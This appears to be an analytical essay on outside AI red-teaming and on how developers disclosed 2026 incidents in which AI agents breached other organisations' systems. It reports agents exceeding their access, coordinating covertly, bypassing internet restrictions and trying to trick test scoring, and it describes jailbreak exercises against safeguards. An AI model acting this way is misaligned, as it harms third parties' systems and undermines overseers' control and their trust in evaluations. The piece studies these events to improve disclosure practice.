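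The British institute's work is a better example of what access can achieve. From May 2025 its staff looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met roughly weekly until GPT-5 came out in August. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

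This is close to the repeated testing with new attacks that a model needs. An uninvited researcher could hardly have done it, because her account would probably have been closed long before the twelfth report. OpenAI's post also includes the institute's judgement that the safeguards were "substantially strengthened", but gives no figures for how often attacks succeeded before and after.

### Government evaluators and publication

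A government evaluator doesn't depend on developers for income, but it has other people to please when deciding whether to publish. In autumn 2024, outside experts took part in a red-teaming exercise for NIST and wrote a report on the vulnerabilities they found. One of them confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report never came out, and points to the timing, January 2025.

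The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises a WIRED investigation in which several people familiar with the matter said that officials withheld the findings to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The participant's post is good evidence that the report stayed unpublished, but the reason is less certain because the explanation is second-hand. An agreement to publish by a fixed date might have led to publication, whoever was in office.

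By contrast, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, didn't tell the companies when it tested in spring 2026 whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would help plan an attack. Its staff got past each product's safeguards in under 12 hours. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the GAO published its report on 18 November but withheld its prompts and methods, and didn't say which product produced which result. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the products.

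The GAO needed no company's permission to publish, but companies may have found it harder to fix the flaws. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes Anthropic's October letter, which asked for more detail so that the company could reproduce the results and possibly strengthen its safeguards. By then the tests were at least four months old. The GAO was right to withhold its methods from the public, given the danger, but it could have sent each company its own results under a promise of confidentiality. SpaceXAI replied that it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests. Without a retest, nobody outside the company can tell whether those improvements would have stopped the GAO's investigators.

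### Whether access is worth the loss of independence

Two recent proposals would make it easier to judge arrangements like these. One is AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation's independence, access and transparency. Considering the three separately is useful because a company can offer plenty of one to distract from a lack of another. The OpenAI pilot offered a lot of access but little transparency, while the GAO had independence but almost no access.

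Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders still lack reliable ways to check whether leading developers' safety and security claims are true. They say AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. They want auditors to use confidential information to verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with set standards. Their scale has four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checks that could detect a company trying to deceive its auditors. The OpenAI pilot examined one internal system for three weeks, so it would be near the bottom of that scale, if it counted as an audit at all. Audits required by law, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, could give auditors a firmer position than a developer's invitation does.

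It is still unclear whether a private finding gets fixed faster. A contract does solve the problem Barton-Cooper had with xAI, since an evaluator working in the company's office will get an answer. The evaluator can also supply the detail Anthropic wanted from the GAO. These advantages probably speed up the first steps, from report to triage. But an evaluator who has given up the right to publish can't set a disclosure deadline, and the old software data suggest that publication makes vendors fix flaws considerably faster. After triage, the speed of a fix depends heavily on whether the flaw threatens the company itself, as a gap in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents would, or mainly other people.

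Comparing repair times can't settle the question, because developers rarely publish them for private findings and choose which successes to announce. OpenAI, for example, publicised a repair that took one business day, but it would have had little reason to publicise a much slower one.

For flaws that could lead to serious harm, deep access is worth some limits on what evaluators publish, because they can't find many of these flaws without it. The limits should cover the method of attack and real trade secrets, but not the existence of a serious finding, the date the company received it, or whether anyone independent has confirmed the fix. An evaluator could publish these three facts on a fixed date, unless the flaw were still unfixed and easy to rediscover.

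The contract should also reserve time to retest the repairs with new attacks before the evaluator's access ends. If the company isn't ready by then, the evaluator should be free to report that the repair is unverified, as METR and Redwood did. The public might have learned more about the repairs from two more days of testing at OpenAI than from a longer summary of the original flaws.

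## How AI companies disclosed failures from their own tests in 2026

Outsiders can't ask about a failure that only the company has noticed. Several developers had failures of this kind in 2026, when AI agents under test or in training got into other organisations' computer systems. Those organisations hadn't agreed to any test, and they needed to know what the agents had read or changed.

### When victims and the public found out

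The last column counts from the event to the first public account by anyone. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Event | Company learned of it | Company told the victim | First public account | Days until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 5 |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August, by one account | 10 September | 23 September, by the prime minister | 97 |
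| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | — | — | — | 4 September, by outside researchers | — |
| OpenAI model in a test run by Irregular | — | 29 July | — | 4 August, by OpenAI | — |
| OpenAI model in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 3 August | — | 4 August, by OpenAI and the institute | 7 to 10 |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July, by Anthropic | At least 91 for the earliest |
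| Meta model | — | — | — | August, apparently by Meta | — |
| Google model at three companies | May | — | — | September, by the press | About 90 or more |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) places Meta's admission in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* dates the Google test to May.

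In four of the eight cases, someone other than the developer told the public first. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents, but only after the Hugging Face attack had drawn wide news coverage to such failures. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that both companies, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, disclosed their incidents months after they happened. The attack may have prompted them to search old records, which would be to their credit, or to publish what they already knew.

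Knowing when each company discovered its failures would help distinguish poor monitoring from late disclosure. If Google discovered only in August what its model had done in May, its monitoring was poor, but if it already knew in May, it kept quiet for months. When the victims found out is just as important, because an organisation that learns of a breach from a newspaper has lost time it could have used to change its passwords.

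### The Hugging Face attack

On 16 July, Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

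OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Willison dates this contact to 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity in the company's research systems. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and wrote to Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. The companies compared records and realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

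OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts from the day of the attack. Both ways of counting are fair, but neither shows whether OpenAI should have known sooner.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI lists three earlier signals:

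- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. They took the store offline and changed some settings, and testing resumed on 7 July.

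The breach of Hugging Face began four days after testing resumed and about 46 days after the first signal. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand in early July that the agents were communicating or why that mattered. This was a failure of triage, because staff saw the behaviour but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood how serious it was.

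OpenAI did much better with another finding from the same weeks, a flaw that the agents had exploited in Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, a day after staff discovered the compromise, and later reported more flaws and helped JFrog check the patches. Security staff have known for decades how to handle a flaw in a supplier's product, but they had no comparable routine for a model that was attacking other people's computers.

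In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said that during the attack on Hugging Face the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that they had got into a few more during other tests. It promised to keep notifying the owners of the services directly, but it gave no dates and didn't name the services. It also didn't say whether the account holders would be told. They would probably have to rely on the services to tell them.

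### How independent METR's investigation was

The dates in that account come mostly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research also investigated the attack and published 91 pages on the same day that OpenAI published its 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They can't confirm what OpenAI knew and when, because their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question.

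Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices under terms that METR describes in detail. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first signal in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The researchers could answer seven questions about how the agents behaved and reasoned, but they agreed not to cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own inquiry or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it commented on the report's emphasis and tone.

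Critics argued that such an inquiry should not be called independent, because a company that can cut passages and decline to invite the same people again has power over what they write, even if it never uses it. Some wanted investigators more like those who examine US air crashes, who don't need an airline's permission. Critics also objected that the researchers couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records.

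METR acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers used to review transcripts, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They used it because they didn't have time to read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. The researchers took no fee, but OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis.

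There are also good reasons to trust the result. OpenAI originally allowed two days on site, then invited the researchers back twice when the first sets of data proved inadequate. In line with its usual redaction statement, METR identifies the important cuts, such as some details of how the main model was trained. The researchers also disagreed with OpenAI on the central question of why the agents broke in. OpenAI had said the agents were after the test answers, but the researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. That motive is arguably more worrying, and an investigator under OpenAI's control could easily have found an excuse to omit it.

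The investigation therefore seems reliable on what the agents did, but it barely covers what the company did, which Hugging Face, a court or a regulator would most need to know. In July, METR had proposed that companies log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, including how the behaviour arose from training. It also wanted independent researchers to conduct or at least review the work (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI's agreement excluded the question about training. METR and Redwood still consider the exercise an excellent precedent, and it probably is one for access to records.

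Axios reported in late August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Prosecutors may obtain information that OpenAI has not disclosed, because a subpoena can require the company to hand over the internal messages of 27 June whether or not it considers them in scope.

### The Australian Medicare portal

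On 18 June, an OpenAI research model collecting figures on public medical spending bypassed the access limits on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and reached files that weren't meant for the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model didn't appear to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Because the known harm was small, the case shows how a company treats a breach it could easily dismiss as minor.

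OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026)). The EU's rules for serious AI incidents allow 2 to 15 days after the provider becomes aware, so a comparison depends on when OpenAI found out. The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, a short Russian news item, says that the company discovered the breach in August while reviewing its models' behaviour. If so, OpenAI took at least 44 days to notice the breach and then 10 to 40 days to notify the agency. The item gives no source for the August date, so these figures are only rough estimates.

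The notice went to the agency's general email address, which Albanese called unacceptable, according to Kıbrıs Genç TV's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi*. OpenAI could have telephoned Australia's cybersecurity agency, whereas a student who finds a flaw by chance may not know whom to contact in a foreign government.

The public waited another 13 days, until Albanese announced the breach in New York. OpenAI isn't solely to blame for that wait, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a later account that draws on emails and text messages, also describes delays in Canberra. Government systems had also failed to detect the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. A task force is checking whether the agent affected three other government health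 websites.

OpenAI could defend the delay in telling the public by saying that it was right to let Australia make the announcement, and 13 days is a short wait by the standards of coordinated disclosure. Neither point justifies a delay in telling the owner, who can't close a hole without knowing about it.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting incidents

The notice to Australia came during a difficult fortnight for OpenAI. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The next day, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). It promised a framework for reporting such behaviour and wrote that it was "past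 time" to define standards (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*).

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September. OpenAI defines *misalignment* as behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. According to Rai, future reports will cover behaviour including unauthorised actions, coordination between models, attempts to evade oversight and failures of existing safeguards. OpenAI may publish a case before it has finished investigating or fixing it.

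Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks.

| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Some technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex cases, including those that may require notice to third parties | None |

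These targets would be a big improvement on OpenAI's past practice, which the company called "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI published six older incidents along with the framework, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which the company discovered several of them. OpenAI had known about the most recent of these, discovered on 9 August, for 38 days, about another for 69 days, and about those discovered on 25 May for 114 days. The target for a case that needs some investigation is twelve business days, usually 16 calendar days, so even the shortest of these delays was more than twice as long.

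The framework's main weakness is that incidents with outside victims are likely to end up on the track without a deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach probably would have too. It wasn't among the six incidents, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Rai reports that security, legal and responsible-disclosure requirements take priority over the framework in serious cases involving third parties.

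This makes some sense, because a hasty report could describe a security flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, or accuse a model of something it didn't do. A complex attack also takes a long time to reconstruct, but a victim doesn't need a reconstruction to start its own checks. Services Australia could have started with a date, the name of the portal and a telephone number. OpenAI could keep its slow process for public reports and add a fixed limit, perhaps three days, for telling anyone whose system its agents have entered.

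The framework also leaves the decision to publish with OpenAI's staff. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and to set up a way of reporting incidents to the US government. Until then, an employee who thinks a colleague has wrongly put a case on the slow track can only object internally.

### When someone else runs the test

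A contractor that runs a test may be the first to know that something has gone wrong. On 29 July, Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and others, told OpenAI that a model had attacked a real website during a hacking exercise, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that happened to match the real site. The exercise was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a set-up mistake left it connected.

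OpenAI (2026) disclosed this failure on 4 August, six days after learning of it. It said the affected third parties had received notice, but not who sent it or when. It also didn't say when the test took place, so outsiders can't tell how long the site's owner went without a warning.

Both companies contributed to the failure. Irregular made the mistake in the set-up and chose the name. OpenAI supplied a model with some safeguards lowered, and could have insisted on checking that the exercise was isolated. The owner of the website shouldn't have to find out which company was more at fault before getting an answer. Irregular could see which site the model had attacked, so it was best placed to stop the test and call the owner that day. OpenAI should then have made sure that Irregular made the call. OpenAI should also answer to the public, because a contractor that depends on developers for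 income, and may have signed a confidentiality agreement, is poorly placed to publicise their models' failures.

A contract could settle this in advance. OpenAI says it is reviewing how it agrees on a test's scope, isolation and stopping conditions, and that it wants clearer rules on who notifies whom. It would help if those rules required the contractor to warn victims directly, without waiting for the developer's approval, and protected it from losing work for doing so.

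Irregular also reported related incidents to other developers whose models it had tested in the same environment. If each developer publishes its own part on its own schedule, outsiders will see several small accidents and may not realise they had a common cause. Only Irregular knows about all the incidents. It plans a paper on how to run such tests safely. The paper will be more useful if it includes a dated list of what went wrong.

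The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem at almost the same time. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a test that began on 25 July. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access but hadn't told them clearly what they could use it for. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August. Both published the next day. Six days is a long time to leave a developer uninformed about its own model, but the public heard within a week of the discovery, sooner than in most cases where a developer ran the test itself.

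### What companies did to their own models

Developers have sometimes acted on problems in their own systems much sooner than they told other people about them. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible and of models derived from it.

In August OpenAI paused some of the training of Astra, its next flagship model, for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Sam Altman said the company did this because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

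OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access on the 20th, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that training run, and by the 25th it had published an account and paused most other work that lets its most capable models use tools. Publishing within five days would meet even the shortest target in its new framework. At the end of the month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

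These decisions are the best evidence that a developer will act on its own findings without an order from a regulator. Shelving a flagship model costs a company far more than emailing the Australian government, so expense can't explain why Services Australia waited 84 days to be told. Fear of legal consequences may explain part of the delay, since an admission invites subpoenas and lawsuits, whereas a pause mostly doesn't. The need for approval may also have slowed the notice, because the people who run a training system can switch it off themselves, but a letter to a foreign government probably has to go through lawyers and executives first.

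OpenAI took nearly all of its stronger measures after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. In early July, when only OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal system, it resumed testing within two days. In late July, when the whole industry was following the case, it shut down the model. The damage was also much worse by then, which may partly explain the stronger response, but OpenAI might not have gone as far if Hugging Face had kept the attack private.
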